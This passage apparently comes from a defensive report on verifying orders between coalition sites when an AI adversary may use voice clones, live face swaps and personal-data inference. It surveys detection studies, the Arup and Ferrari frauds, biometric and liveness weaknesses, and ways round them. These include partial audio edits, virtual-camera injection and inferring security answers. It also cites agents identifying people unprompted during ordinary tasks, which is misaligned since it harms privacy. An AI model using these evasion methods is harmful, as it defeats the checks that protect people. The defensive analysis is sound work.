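The main reason is probably that the studies used different kinds of recordings. Barrington's speakers recorded all their clips through the same web application, most likely in one sitting. Tang and Groh took their clips from separate interviews and podcasts, where the microphone, the room and the speaker's mood all vary. They also used a different cloning service, Cartesia.

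Listeners rejected the 41% of clones not counted in the 59%, but they also rejected 31% of the matching genuine pairs, which included the same recordings Tang and Groh had used to make the clones. Cloning therefore raised the rejection rate by only about ten percentage points, so the 41% overstates how often people detect clones.

### Why people reject genuine voices

A person's voice changes with tiredness, illness, mood and surroundings. Earlier research cited by Tang and Groh found that listeners tend to mistake two recordings of one speaker for two people, though less so when they know the speaker. A coordinator calling from a car park at five in the morning may well sound like someone else.

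Judgements about whether a voice is human also depend on what else the listener has heard. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, played the same 40 genuine recordings to two groups of 50 people. One group heard them mixed with generic synthetic voices, which imitated nobody in particular, and called 81% of the genuine recordings human. The other group heard them mixed with clones and called only 62% of them human, barely more than the 58% for the clones themselves. The researchers suggest that good fakes make listeners second-guess themselves. (They had also removed breaths and hesitations from all the recordings, which may have made the genuine ones sound less natural.)

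A coalition that warns its members about voice clones should expect a similar loss of confidence in genuine calls. Suppose the eleven other sites refuse any spoken order that sounds synthetic, and each judges a genuine voice to be real 67% of the time, as Barrington's listeners did. If their errors are independent, all eleven will act on a genuine order only about 1% of the time.

### Whether it helps to know the speaker

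Close friends may be harder to fool. A friend has heard the coordinator laugh, argue and talk with a cold, while a clone made from a conference talk is based only on how the coordinator sounded there. Recognising a familiar voice also draws on long-term memory, whereas a listener who doesn't know the speaker has to compare clips by sound. In *VIPBench*, 78% of the judgements came from trials in which the listener didn't identify the speaker, so its results mostly describe how people judge strangers' voices.

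In a German experiment, by contrast, Barnekow and colleagues cloned the voice of a university professor whom the participants knew, and the participants recognised the clone as a fake in only 37% of cases. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) includes this result in its review of earlier studies. The 102 participants could also answer "no idea", so 37% isn't necessarily worse than guessing. Students mostly hear a professor lecture, and lectures are the kind of speech that is easiest to find and clone. Most coalition members would know their coordinator in a similar way, which is much less closely than they would know a friend of twenty years.

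Lavan and colleagues report that listeners who don't know a speaker tend to rate the clone as warmer and more competent than the genuine voice. When the voice is familiar or their own, how favourably they rate the clone depends on how closely it resembles the original. People who know a voice therefore seem to notice how good the copy is, which supports the argument about friends, but we can't tell from this how often a good copy would fool a friend.

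Even if friends are very hard to fool, this would protect only about 3% of the possible pairs in the coalition (1,500 of 44,850) if each of the 300 members knows ten others well. Members can also become familiar with the wrong voice. When Barrington and colleagues played two clips of the same clone, the median listener judged them to be the same person every time. If the adversary uses a clone of the coordinator's voice to make the first call to a new shift leader, the shift leader will know the coordinator by that voice, and the real coordinator may later sound like an impostor.

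### Distraction, training and video

Participants in these experiments usually have no other task while they listen. Gohsen and colleagues had 30 people listen to genuine and cloned newsreaders while watching a stream of digits and pressing a button whenever a 3 followed a 1. Their accuracy was 66%, compared with 68% without the digits, a difference that could easily be chance. When the clips accompanied news footage that didn't show the newsreader, accuracy rose to 75%. The researchers think a second stimulus may help some people concentrate, but the footage always came last, so practice may have contributed to the improvement.

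This is weak evidence that distraction is harmless. Watching for a 3 after a 1 is easy compared with running a control room during an attack, and the participants were not on a call with a superior demanding action within four minutes.

Training seems to help a little. In the studies Sun and colleagues reviewed, hearing examples of fakes beforehand improved detection slightly, and a short course on cues such as pauses and audible breaths mainly helped people with clips they had been unsure about. Barrington's listeners often mentioned background noise as a cue, but it made no measurable difference to their results. An adversary could also use any list of cues in the coalition's manual to improve its fakes.

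The evidence on video is less consistent. Barrington and colleagues cite studies in which people did no better than chance at telling AI-generated portraits from photographs, and only slightly better with videos of people talking. In another study, people were at least 80% accurate with political speeches. Many of the speakers in that study were famous, and viewers could judge what they said as well as the picture. All of these studies used finished images or clips.

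Most of the evidence on live face swaps comes from demonstrations and crimes. In 2024 the Hong Kong police advised people to ask a caller to turn their head and to watch for distortions. Thatcher now says that looking for glitches doesn't help. He has an interest in saying so because he sells training, but the head-turning test will stop working anyway once face-swapping software can handle the movement.

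Faked video can also make people act before they think about who made it. According to FOX 35 Orlando, a prankster in Florida showed a sheriff's deputy an AI-generated clip of four men climbing into the deputy's patrol car, and the deputy ran outside with a hand on his weapon.

### The Arup video call

In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a large engineering firm based in London, received a message in the name of the chief financial officer in Britain. It mentioned a secret transaction, and the employee correctly suspected phishing (a fraudulent message meant to trick the recipient into giving something away). The sender then invited the employee to a video conference. The US television station KTVZ reports that the employee put the doubts aside because the other people on the call looked and sounded like colleagues.

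In a HK$200 million scam in Hong Kong, the other people in an employee's video conference were all fakes. Police told Hong Kong Free Press that the fraudsters had used public video and audio from YouTube (*Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam*, 2024). The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million* describes a meeting with four to six staff, in which the supposed finance chief spent most of the time giving instructions and then left in a hurry. The fraudsters had recorded the whole conference in advance, according to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator, so nobody on the screen could have responded to the employee. They sent further instructions by instant message.

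Over a week, the employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totalling HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million). South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam* reports that Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim and said the fraudsters had not compromised its internal systems. The fraud therefore required only the lowest of the three levels of adversary, one that can only imitate.

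An unexpected question would probably have exposed the recording, though an impostor using a live face swap could have stayed and answered it. Tyler Chan of the Hong Kong police explained that subordinates generally don't interrupt their superiors, and that fraudsters pretend to be busy so that nobody asks for clarification.

The video call did more damage than the message because it removed a suspicion that would probably have stopped the fraud. The employee treated the call as a check on the message, but the same people were behind both. The extra colleagues added to the deception because five familiar faces feel like five separate confirmations, even though whoever controls the call can fake as many as they like.

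Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, said in the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025) that copying a voice, an image or even a video now takes "very little technical skill".

### A cloned captain and impersonated chief executives

In November 2026, US prosecutors announced charges against three men who allegedly targeted thousands of companies by impersonating executives and lawyers, and stole about $129 million. The Korea Times' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs, attorneys* (2026) describes the alleged scheme. The men emailed an employee, often in accounting, in the chief executive's name and asked for help with a confidential deal. They followed up with a phone or video call, using AI to mimic the executive's voice and sometimes face. The "executive" then referred the employee to a lawyer at a major firm, whom the men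 also impersonated, and the lawyer gave the payment instructions.

The employee probably didn't know what the lawyer should sound like, so had nothing to compare the voice with. The cloned executive only had to vouch for a stranger. A cloned coordinator could likewise vouch for a "new liaison officer" in a ten-second call, and that officer could then order the disconnection of site 7.

One of the accused kept a handwritten script for the fake lawyer's part, including lines to stop victims from discussing the calls with colleagues, according to Help Net Security's *Trio accused of using deepfake CEOs and bogus lawyers to scam businesses* (2026). The fraud could fail when someone else got involved. IBTimes UK's *Three Men Indicted Over Alleged $129 Million AI Fraud Using Fake CEOs* (2026) reports that an employee at a New York investment bank authorised a transfer of about $2.8 million, but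 the back office stopped it. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Fraudsters allegedly used AI to impersonate CEOs* advises people to look at the request itself, since urgency and secrecy are warning signs whatever the caller sounds like.

In a cruder scheme in Osceola County, Florida, callers posing as sheriff's deputies threatened at least 40 residents with arrest and demanded money, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *AI scammers clone deputies’ voices to demand money from Osceola County residents*. One voicemail used the cloned voice of a real captain, Steve Moser, along with his photo. Cole (2026), in *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff’s Voice*, mistakenly calls Moser the sheriff. The sheriff's office knows of nobody who paid.

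The actual sheriff, Chris Blackmon, pointed out that anyone who looked Moser up would find a matching voice and face. Checking this way would have made a careful resident more confident in the fake, because scammers can build a clone from the same public recordings the resident would find. A shift leader who compares a call with an old video of the coordinator faces the same problem.

### How much a familiar voice should change a member's mind

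Suppose the shift leader at site 7 thinks a call is equally likely to be genuine or a clone. If the caller sounds like the coordinator, the chance that the call is genuine rises to 0.69 / (0.69 + 0.59), or 54%, based on the figures from *VIPBench*. If the caller sounds like somebody else, it falls to 43%. Asking whether the voice sounds human works slightly better. With Barrington's figures, the chance rises to 63% if the voice sounds human and falls to 35% if it doesn't. Recognition is still useful against an impostor without a clone, since a match then raises the chance to 73%.

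These figures assume that genuine and fake calls are equally common. If the adversary makes nineteen fake calls for every genuine one, only about 8% of the calls that sound human will be genuine. The figures also describe average clones. An adversary can generate a hundred versions of an order and use the most convincing one, and Tang and Groh acknowledge that knowing which clones listeners accept could help fraudsters.

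A suspicious voice is about as weak as evidence as a convincing one, but acting on suspicion only takes a member a few minutes for another check, whereas acting on trust means disconnecting site 7. So it makes sense to encourage members to report anything odd about a call, however vague. They shouldn't refuse the order on that basis alone, because about a third of genuine voices sounded synthetic to Barrington's listeners, and an adversary with access to the phone network could add noise or delay to make the real coordinator sound fake. When the voice is convincing, members should still carry out the check they would require if the same order had arrived as a text message.

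## Voice biometrics and liveness checks

A coalition could have software make this judgement instead of the shift leader. A phone system at site 7 could compare each caller with a stored record of the coordinator's voice, and a video system could check that a live face is in front of the camera. Software doesn't get tired or defer to a superior. But it measures features of a voice or face, and a good fake reproduces many of those features.

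### How speaker verification works

Speaker verification begins with enrolment. The coordinator speaks for a while, and a neural network turns the recording into a vector, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers that describes the voice. The network has learned from thousands of speakers to produce similar vectors for two recordings of one person and dissimilar vectors for two different people. When somebody calls and claims to be the coordinator, the network makes a second vector from the caller's speech. The system then calculates a similarity score, usually this one:

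similarity = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

Here x is the enrolled vector and y is the caller's. The system multiplies the two vectors number by number, adds up the results and divides by the product of the vectors' lengths. If each vector had only two numbers, an enrolled vector of (3, 4) and a caller's vector of (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96. Identical vectors score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0. The system accepts the caller if the score is above a threshold.

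Engineers usually set the threshold by testing the system on recordings of many other people and adjusting it until almost none of them pass. None of those people is trying to sound like the coordinator, so the test only measures how often a stranger happens to have a similar voice. But cloning software often works from a list of numbers describing the target's voice, much like the list the system stores. A low false acceptance rate for strangers therefore puts no limit on the rate for clones.

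A voice authentication system that rejects nearly all human impostors can still accept many cloned voices. In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set a threshold that let through 0.01% of human impostors. They then gave three open-source cloning tools 20 minutes of speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers. The system accepted 43% of the clones from the least successful tool, 56% from the next and 83% from the best. The lowest of these rates is over 4,000 times the rate for human impostors.

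Raising the threshold would not solve the problem. The pass rates suggest the threshold was between 0.56 and 0.60. Two genuine recordings of one person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8, and clones from the best tool averaged 0.68, so a threshold that stopped most of them would often lock out the real coordinator too. Hong and colleagues tested a research model they had trained themselves, so a commercial product might do better or worse, although they present their result as a weakness of commercial systems. An adversary could also score its clones on a similar model of its own and send only the best one.

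### Detecting synthetic speech

Many systems therefore add an anti-spoofing detector, a second program that looks for traces of speech synthesis regardless of who is speaking. *Large Audio Language Models for Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification* (Savelyeva, Perunova and colleagues, 2026) reports that most current designs either run the detector and the speaker-verification program one after the other or merge their scores.

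Researchers usually rate detectors by their equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal. At that threshold, a detector with an equal error rate of 5% accepts 5% of fakes and rejects 5% of genuine recordings, so lower is better. The measure also works for speaker verification. *Pop Goes the Verifier* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which one system's equal error rate was 6.1% against human impostors and 32.6% against synthetic speech.

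Hong and colleagues trained a detector that had an equal error rate of 0.83% on speech from the three cloning tools used in its training and 24.84% on speech from eight other tools. The second test used only 326 clips, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the practical difference is large. If an adversary sends nineteen fakes for every genuine message, a message that passes the detector has an 86% chance of being genuine at the lower error rate and 14% at the higher one.

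An average error rate across many synthesis tools can also hide a much higher rate for the tool an adversary would pick. In *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025), one system's error rate on a public test ranged from about 1% for some tools to 24% for another.

People who build detectors answer that more varied training data is the remedy, and they have some good evidence. *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025) tested detectors on speech from nine commercial services. On one of these, a better training mix raised the share of fakes caught from 76% to 92%. *Teffic-Audio* (2026) describes a detector with an equal error rate of 1.5% across 14 public test sets, though its training data included the official training portions of some of those sets.

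The company Neural Defend reports still lower rates for its own product. Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, give an equal error rate of 0.14% on a test of 680,774 recordings, many of which had gone through the kinds of compression that phone networks and messaging apps use. This is much better than Hong's detector, and it weakens the argument that detectors always fail on unfamiliar tools. But the same detector does badly in other conditions:

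| Kind of fake | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Whole clip synthetic, original file | 99.8% |
| Fakes collected from social media | 79% |
| Synthetic speech played through a loudspeaker and recorded again | 58% |
| Genuine sentence with one word replaced | 31–37%, depending on the editing tool |
| Genuine clip with less than a tenth replaced | 2–4% |

An adversary could exploit the weaknesses in the last three rows with existing technology. It could play a clone through a loudspeaker next to a phone, or take a genuine recording of the coordinator ordering the disconnection of site 4 and replace only the digit. The detector rated most of the partial fakes it missed as almost certainly genuine, so a stricter threshold would not catch them. Selvarajan and colleagues also note that their tests don't measure resistance to an attacker who adapts to the detector. A coalition's adversary would adapt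 its fakes if it could get a copy of the detector.

### Fakes shown to the camera and fakes that bypass it

Face recognition has the same weakness, since a photo of the coordinator has the coordinator's features. Systems therefore add a liveness check, meant to show that a live person is in front of the sensor. A passive check only analyses the picture, while an interactive one requires the person to do something, such as turn their head or put a hand across their face.

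In a presentation attack, an attacker holds a printed photo, a screen or a mask up to the camera. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports how well products caught these attacks in tests by the US Department of Homeland Security. Only one of twelve passive products met the department's minimum standard for catching fakes. It missed 1.7% of them and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. Three of the six interactive products met the same standard. One of them stopped every fake but rejected about 6% of genuine users.

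In video injection, the attacker feeds synthetic video into the application in place of the camera's picture. The usual tool is a virtual camera, a program that the computer treats as an ordinary webcam. Streamers use virtual cameras for harmless effects, but an impostor can use the same software to send a live face swap into a call. The fake is never held up to a lens, so it has no paper edge or screen glare for a check to detect. Good results against presentation attacks are therefore weak evidence that a check can detect injection.

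### Asking the caller to move

An interactive check defeats a video made in advance, like the one in the HK$200 million fraud, but a live face swap can follow the impostor's movements. The check can ask for unusual movements in the hope that the face-swap software will produce visible errors.

*Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 108 live sessions. Six volunteers each recorded six sessions as themselves and twelve in which they used the face-swap programs DeepFaceLive and FaceFusion, through a virtual camera, to appear as somebody else. In each session, the volunteer held still for two seconds and then received five to nine random requests. A detector not trained on either program scored how fake each stretch of video looked.

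The table shows how well those scores separated fakes from genuine video. Each figure is the chance that the detector rated a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine video. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

| Request | DeepFaceLive | FaceFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Hold still | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Change expression | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Turn or lean the head | 0.93 | 0.94 |
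| Cover part of the face with a hand | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Two actions at once | 0.93 | 0.87 |

Head movements had the highest or nearly the highest figure against both programs, and smiling or raising the eyebrows made little difference. With six volunteers, though, most of these differences could be due to chance. The clearest result was that covering the face made FaceFusion's fakes harder to detect than holding still did. The researchers had switched on a FaceFusion option that recognises a hand in front of the face and leaves it out of the swap. They didn't test the program with it off, so they can't be sure it was the cause.

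The figure rose to 0.988 when averaged over all the requests in a session, compared with 0.878 for holding still. Some of that gain may come from having more video to average, because the holding-still stage lasted only two seconds. The complete system, which also checked whether people did as asked, missed two of the 72 attacks and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions.

Response time helped somewhat to identify impostors. For a typical volunteer, the system took about a second longer to register the requested action in attack sessions than in genuine ones, and attack sessions were slower for all six volunteers. A session's average response time alone separated attacks from genuine sessions with a figure of 0.73. Covering the face helped least with FaceFusion's picture but produced the strongest timing signal. However, the extra second includes the time the software needs to draw the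 face and pass it through the virtual camera, so faster hardware would shorten it. A genuine member on a poor connection might also respond as slowly as an impostor.

For a coalition, this supports asking for several random movements and having software analyse the result, rather than relying on one trick. FaceFusion suggests that developers can deal with a trick once they know about it.

### Checking the camera itself

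Another approach is to check whether the camera is real instead of examining the face. In *Virtual camera detection*, Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues (2025) used a web page to request odd settings from the user's camera, such as a picture 11 or 3,001 pixels high, and recorded what the camera did and how long it took. A physical camera usually needs time to reconfigure its hardware, while a virtual one changes a setting in software. In one pair of sessions, the real camera took over fifty times as long as the virtual one on four of six requests. The virtual camera also got stuck at a height of 360 pixels.

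Across 32,812 sessions with many kinds of devices, the differences were less clear. The system rejected 14.6% of genuine users when set to miss 10% of virtual cameras, and 68.3% when set to miss only 1%. More training data improved these figures.

The test also relies on accurate responses from the device under suspicion. An attacker who controls the device can falsify the camera's responses, or insert the video at a later stage so that the application never interacts with a virtual camera. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues argue that falsifying the responses probably takes more expertise and effort than it is worth. That may be true for someone opening fraudulent bank accounts, but the effort would be well worth it for an AI system that can write software easily and has a data centre to protect.

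A better defence is device attestation, in which a chip in the phone signs a statement about the phone's hardware and software, using a key that the manufacturer installed. The coalition could issue such phones and accept video only from them. But it would then rely on a secret key in the phone, so the phone might as well use a key to sign the order directly.

### What the US guidelines require

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets the rules for how federal agencies identify people online. Its current *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4), finalized in July 2025, forbid voice comparison for logging in. They allow other biometrics only together with a physical authenticator, a device that holds a secret, and agencies must always offer an alternative that doesn't use biometrics.

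Face recognition must include presentation attack detection, and no more than one in 10,000 strangers may pass as a given user. Hong and colleagues used the same 0.01% rate, which NIST acknowledges doesn't account for active impersonation.

The target for presentation attacks is looser, requiring that fewer than 7% succeed. A system that meets this target may allow ten failed attempts in a row before imposing a delay. If each attempt independently had a 7% chance of success, an attacker would succeed within ten tries about half the time. This risk is tolerable mainly because the attacker also needs the user's physical device.

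A companion volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), on enrolling people, covers injection and forged media. Services that enrol people remotely must look for virtual cameras, emulated devices and phones with their built-in restrictions removed. They must analyse all submitted images and video for signs of forgery and send the data over a protected channel. NIST recommends attestation but doesn't require it. Staff who conduct live video interviews must also make random requests. NIST's examples include moving an object between the camera and the face, but Firc's results suggest that one may be a poor choice against current software. NIST acknowledges that liveness checks can't stop every attack of this kind.

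### Biometrics on leaders' crisis hotlines

*Securing the Signal* (Steins, 2025), published by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, proposes using biometrics to protect the hotlines between nuclear-armed states, where a false message could do even more damage. It suggests that each hotline device should scan the sender's voice, fingerprint, retina or face and let only verified users send critical messages. Countries could choose one kind of scan or combine several, and could also use preset codes for particular messages, such as "No launch detected".

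Voiceprints are the weakest part of the plan. A head of state's voice is among the easiest to clone because there are often hundreds of hours of public recordings, while Hong's tools had 20 minutes of recordings. Steins recognizes some of this and rates voiceprints as medium in security and high in risk of misuse, but still includes them among the options. A hotline that relied on a voiceprint alone would not meet NIST's requirements for logging in to a federal website.

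Fingerprint or iris scans on a dedicated device in a guarded room are much easier to defend. An AI system elsewhere can't put a finger on the sensor, so it would have to break into the device to inject a false scan. But the receiving country still has to trust the result. If the sender's device makes the comparison, the receiver learns only that a rival government's equipment approved the sender. If the receiver makes the comparison, the sender's government has to give its leader's biometric data to a rival. Steins mentions privacy and political resistance as obstacles, and they would probably be hardest to overcome when the countries decide who makes the comparison.

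A scan can also reject the right person. NIST recommends keeping the rate of these errors below 5%. Such an error is a nuisance for someone logging in, but it could be disastrous for a leader trying to explain a missile launch over a hotline. The hotline would need another way to authenticate the leader, which an impostor could try to use by claiming that the scanner had failed.

### Layers, local keys and leaked data

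Defenders of biometrics don't claim that any single check is enough. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues suggest setting virtual-camera detection leniently and leaving later checks to catch what it misses. If it misses 10% of attacks and Firc's system misses 2.8% of those, only 0.28% get through both. An attacker then needs a convincing face swap, a way around the camera test and enough computing power to respond quickly, which will put off many criminals. But together the two checks also reject about 24% of genuine users.

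The 0.28% figure assumes that the checks fail independently. An adversary that can insert video after the camera test has defeated one layer, and if it also controls the application that analyses the face, it has defeated the other. This is a common-cause compromise, in which one failure defeats several supposedly independent checks at once. Layered checks therefore protect better against an adversary that can only imitate people than against one that has taken over devices.

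The case for biometrics is strongest when the face or voice is never transmitted. When the coordinator signs an order with a fingerprint-protected phone, the phone checks the fingerprint internally and then signs with a private key stored in its hardware. Site 7 receives only the signature. An adversary with perfect copies of the coordinator's finger, face and voice still can't produce that signature without the phone, although an infected phone can be misused. The fingerprint only stops someone who finds or steals the phone from using the key.

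If a central server makes the comparison instead, anyone who can send it a convincing fake can attack from anywhere, and the server holds the biometric data of all 300 members. NIST recommends local comparison because central systems make large-scale attacks easier.

A leak from such a server would be hard to repair. An adversary who had the coordinator's stored voice vector could privately test clones against it until one passed. Some systems store a transformed version of the data that they can cancel and replace, but NIST notes that few such products are available. Replacing the stored version also doesn't stop the adversary from using photos and recordings that are already public.

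Kerckhoffs wanted the secret part of a system to be easy to change, and a face or a voice is neither secret nor easy to change. The coalition can replace a member's leaked private key and tell everybody to reject the old one. But if data that lets the adversary imitate a member's voice leaks, the member still has the same voice, so the coalition may have to permanently stop using voice checks for that person.

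## Questions only the real person could answer

The shift leader at site 7 can also test what a caller knows. A leaked answer is easier to replace than a copied voice, because the shift leader can ask about something else. Security engineers call this knowledge-based authentication, a term that covers two different practices. A bank or website stores a customer's answers to standard questions, such as "What was your mother's maiden name?", and asks for them again later. Two people who know each other can instead improvise a question about something they did together.

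### Stored answers

A good stored question has an answer that strangers can't guess and the owner won't forget. In *It's no secret*, Schechter, Brush and Egelman (2009) tested the questions that the four most popular webmail providers used for resetting passwords. Participants answered the questions, and their acquaintances tried to guess the answers. Acquaintances whom the participants wouldn't have trusted with their passwords guessed 17% correctly. Participants forgot 20% of their own answers within six months.

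Strangers can guess too, because many people share the same answers. The Register's *Password reset questions dead easy to guess* (2010) describes a study of 270 million names taken from Facebook, which found that an attacker has a one in 80 chance of guessing an answer such as a mother's maiden name within three attempts. An adversary that tried this on all 300 members would succeed with about four.

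Bonneau, Caron and colleagues (2015) analysed the first large collection of real answers to security questions, from Google's account recovery system, in *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery*. Bursztein and Caron (2015) summarise the results in *New Research*. An attacker who guessed "pizza" would be right about the favourite food of 19.7% of English-speaking users, and ten guesses would find the city of birth of 39% of Korean-speaking users. Users often couldn't remember the answers to potentially safer questions. Only 22% could recall their library card number, and only 9% their frequent flyer number.

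Asking two questions instead of one makes guessing harder but also locks out more of the real owners:

| Question | Guessed within ten tries | Recalled by the owner |
|---|---|---|
| City of birth | 6.9% | 79% |
| Father's middle name | 14.6% | 74% |
| Both | 1% | 59% |

The figures for both questions together come from multiplying the separate figures, which assumes the answers are independent. But an adversary with the family's records would have both answers.

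Some users invented answers to make them harder to guess, but this made them easier to guess because people tend to invent the same ones. Many accounts shared the same supposed phone number. Bonneau and colleagues also found that people remember untrue answers less well. In the same talk, they recalled how somebody broke into the American politician Sarah Palin's Yahoo account in 2008, where the security questions were her date of birth and where she had met her husband.

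NIST's *Authenticators and Verifiers* explains why the agency withdrew security questions from its list of accepted methods. The answers are often "private but not secret". People don't announce their mother's maiden name, but relatives, old classmates and public registers all have it. People also give the same answers to several sites, so a break-in at one exposes the others. Sites often have to store the answers in readable form, because someone who registered "Central High" may later type "Central High School". They can scramble a stored password because its owner will type it the same way each time.

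NIST's current rules forbid services to use such questions to verify identity. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* also forbids them to prompt for security questions when a user chooses a password. A coalition has no reason to be more lenient, so it shouldn't keep a file of members' answers to questions like the name of their first pet.

### The call to Ferrari

Improvised questions have a better record, although the evidence is mostly anecdotal. In July 2024, an executive at the Italian carmaker Ferrari received WhatsApp messages from someone posing as the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question* (Lepido, 2024) reports that the messages came from an unfamiliar number and mentioned a big acquisition and a confidentiality agreement to sign. The impostor then phoned, convincingly imitating Vigna's southern Italian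 accent, and said that the deal was too confidential for his usual phone and required a currency-hedge transaction.

The executive noticed something slightly mechanical in the intonation. He apologised, said he needed to identify the caller, and asked for the title of the book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier. The caller hung up. (The book was *Decalogue of Complexity* by Alberto Felice De Toni.)

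It was a good question because the conversation was recent enough for Vigna to remember and nobody could guess the title. But the executive asked it only because he was already suspicious, and he might not have questioned a better clone. If Vigna had recommended the book by email, an intruding adversary could also have found the answer there.

### Buterin's argument for asking

The Arup fraud prompted Vitalik Buterin to write the essay "Ask security questions" in February 2024. In the version republished as *Vitalik's new article* (2024), he recommends asking about something that both people know and the other person should remember, but that isn't on the internet and is hard to guess. Ideally, even someone who had broken into company and government databases wouldn't know it. He prefers small details, such as a particular joke, because other people are less likely to come across them by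 accident. If a question has only a few plausible answers, he advises adding another question.

Buterin explains why digital signatures, which many of his readers would have proposed instead, aren't enough on their own. Some cryptocurrency wallets release money only when several people sign. When one owner asks the others to approve a payment, they are supposed to consider whether the request comes from that owner or from a thief who has stolen the owner's key. If they accept a signature made with that same key as proof of identity, a thief with one key can take everything, and requiring the other signatures adds no security.

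The same applies if site 7 receives a correctly signed order and "confirms" it by asking for a second signature from the same phone. A question about last week's conversation tests knowledge that isn't stored in the key. It helps much less against a kidnapper, the other danger Buterin mentions, because a coordinator under threat can still remember the conversation.

Buterin distinguishes the questions people ask each other from those a bank's call centre asks, since a friend and a bank know different things about a person. Some of NIST's reasons for withdrawing stored questions don't apply to improvised ones, because nobody has to store the answer and the asker can choose a question the adversary had no chance to prepare for. But an adversary may still be able to find or guess the answer, and Buterin's examples vary a good deal in how well they prevent this. One asks where the two people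 last had dinner, which a bank or a phone company may know. Another asks whom the other person suggested contacting last week, which may be in somebody's messages. A third asks about a friend's joke about an ancient politician, which is less likely to be on record, but an adversary might guess the politician because people joke about a limited number of them.

### From personal records to a likely answer

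Suppose the shift leader asks the coordinator, "Where did we have dinner after the March conference?" If there are 50 plausible restaurants near the venue, all equally likely, the answer has log₂ 50, or about 5.6, bits of entropy, and an impostor has a 2% chance of guessing it.

An adversary with access to personal data can answer such questions much better. A leaked hotel database gives the dates of the coordinator's stay. The coordinator's mailbox contains the conference programme, and the calendar has a dinner entry naming a district with five restaurants. A card payment record would show which restaurant it was.

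| What the adversary knows | Restaurants left | Entropy | Chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only where the conference was | 50 | 5.6 bits | 2% |
| The calendar entry | 5 | 2.3 bits | 20% |
| The card payment | 1 | 0 bits | 100% |

If the coordinator paid in cash, other records may still reveal details of the dinner. Either diner may have photographed the food, and Buterin warns that a language model may recognise the restaurant from such a photo. One of them may have complained about the squid in a chat the next morning. Location data can also reveal the restaurant, even if the seller has removed the names. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) cites earlier research in which four points in place and time were enough to single out 95% of people in mobile phone data. An adversary that knows four such points for the coordinator can probably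 find the coordinator's record and see the rest of their movements, including the dinner.

The adversary can also guess. If the coordinator eats Portuguese food whenever possible and there is one Portuguese restaurant nearby, a guess might be right 30% of the time without any record of that evening. A caller could instead give a vague answer, such as "That place near the station, I forget the name", which fits several restaurants, and a helpful shift leader may supply the name.

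### What AI systems can work out from text

Before language models, someone had to read all this material and piece it together, which was worth doing only for important targets. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first broad study of whether language models can infer personal attributes from what people write. It found that models could do this at a scale not previously possible, and that removing identifying details from the text didn't prevent it. It also looked at chatbots that draw out personal information with harmless-sounding questions. An adversary that members already use as an assistant could collect their memories this way without breaking into anything.

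By 2026, Lermen and colleagues had tested whether an AI agent could identify people from anonymous text. They collected 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their profiles to LinkedIn. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave the agent a summary of each person's posts and access to the web. It correctly named 226 people (67%) and was wrong about 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. At that price, investigating all 300 members of the coalition would cost at most $1,200.

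A coalition's adversary would more often start with a known member and look for the anonymous accounts where that member talks more freely. Lermen and colleagues also tested this, by matching 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When set so that 99% of its reported matches were correct, their system correctly matched 45% of the profiles, compared with 0.1% for an older method that didn't use language models. The people in these tests had openly linked their accounts, so they were probably easier to identify than people who try to stay anonymous.

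People who share more are much easier to identify. In a third test, on Reddit users who discussed films in more than one forum, the system found 3% of those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more (with 90% of its matches correct). This is also a reason to avoid Buterin's suggestion of asking what a friend thought of a film. People repeat their opinions elsewhere, and the possible answers are few enough to guess.

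Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated a well-known attack on anonymised Netflix ratings. With the least information available, AI agents identified 79.2% of the people, compared with 56.0% for the classical method. Agents sometimes also identified people during ordinary tasks without being asked.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, generated 822 interviews based on public information about real people, and the best models named the right person in 47% to 48% of them. Masking names of people, places and organisations did little to prevent this. In a sample of interviews that models had identified before masking, at least one model still succeeded on 85.3% afterwards. Replacing true details with plausible false ones halved the average accuracy, but several models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and identified the person anyway.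 A coalition therefore can't count on protecting its members by posting a few false details about them online.

These experiments measured whether a model could work out who somebody is, not whether it could work out what two friends said at dinner. A model can't infer a random remark that left no trace. But a model that can match scattered details to a person can also use them to narrow down a list of 50 restaurants. The agents used clues that a skilled investigator would also have noticed, and Lermen and colleagues argue that the main change is in cost. A skilled investigator is unlikely to spend hours on most people's dinners, but an AI adversary could quickly do this for every member.

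### Questions that still work

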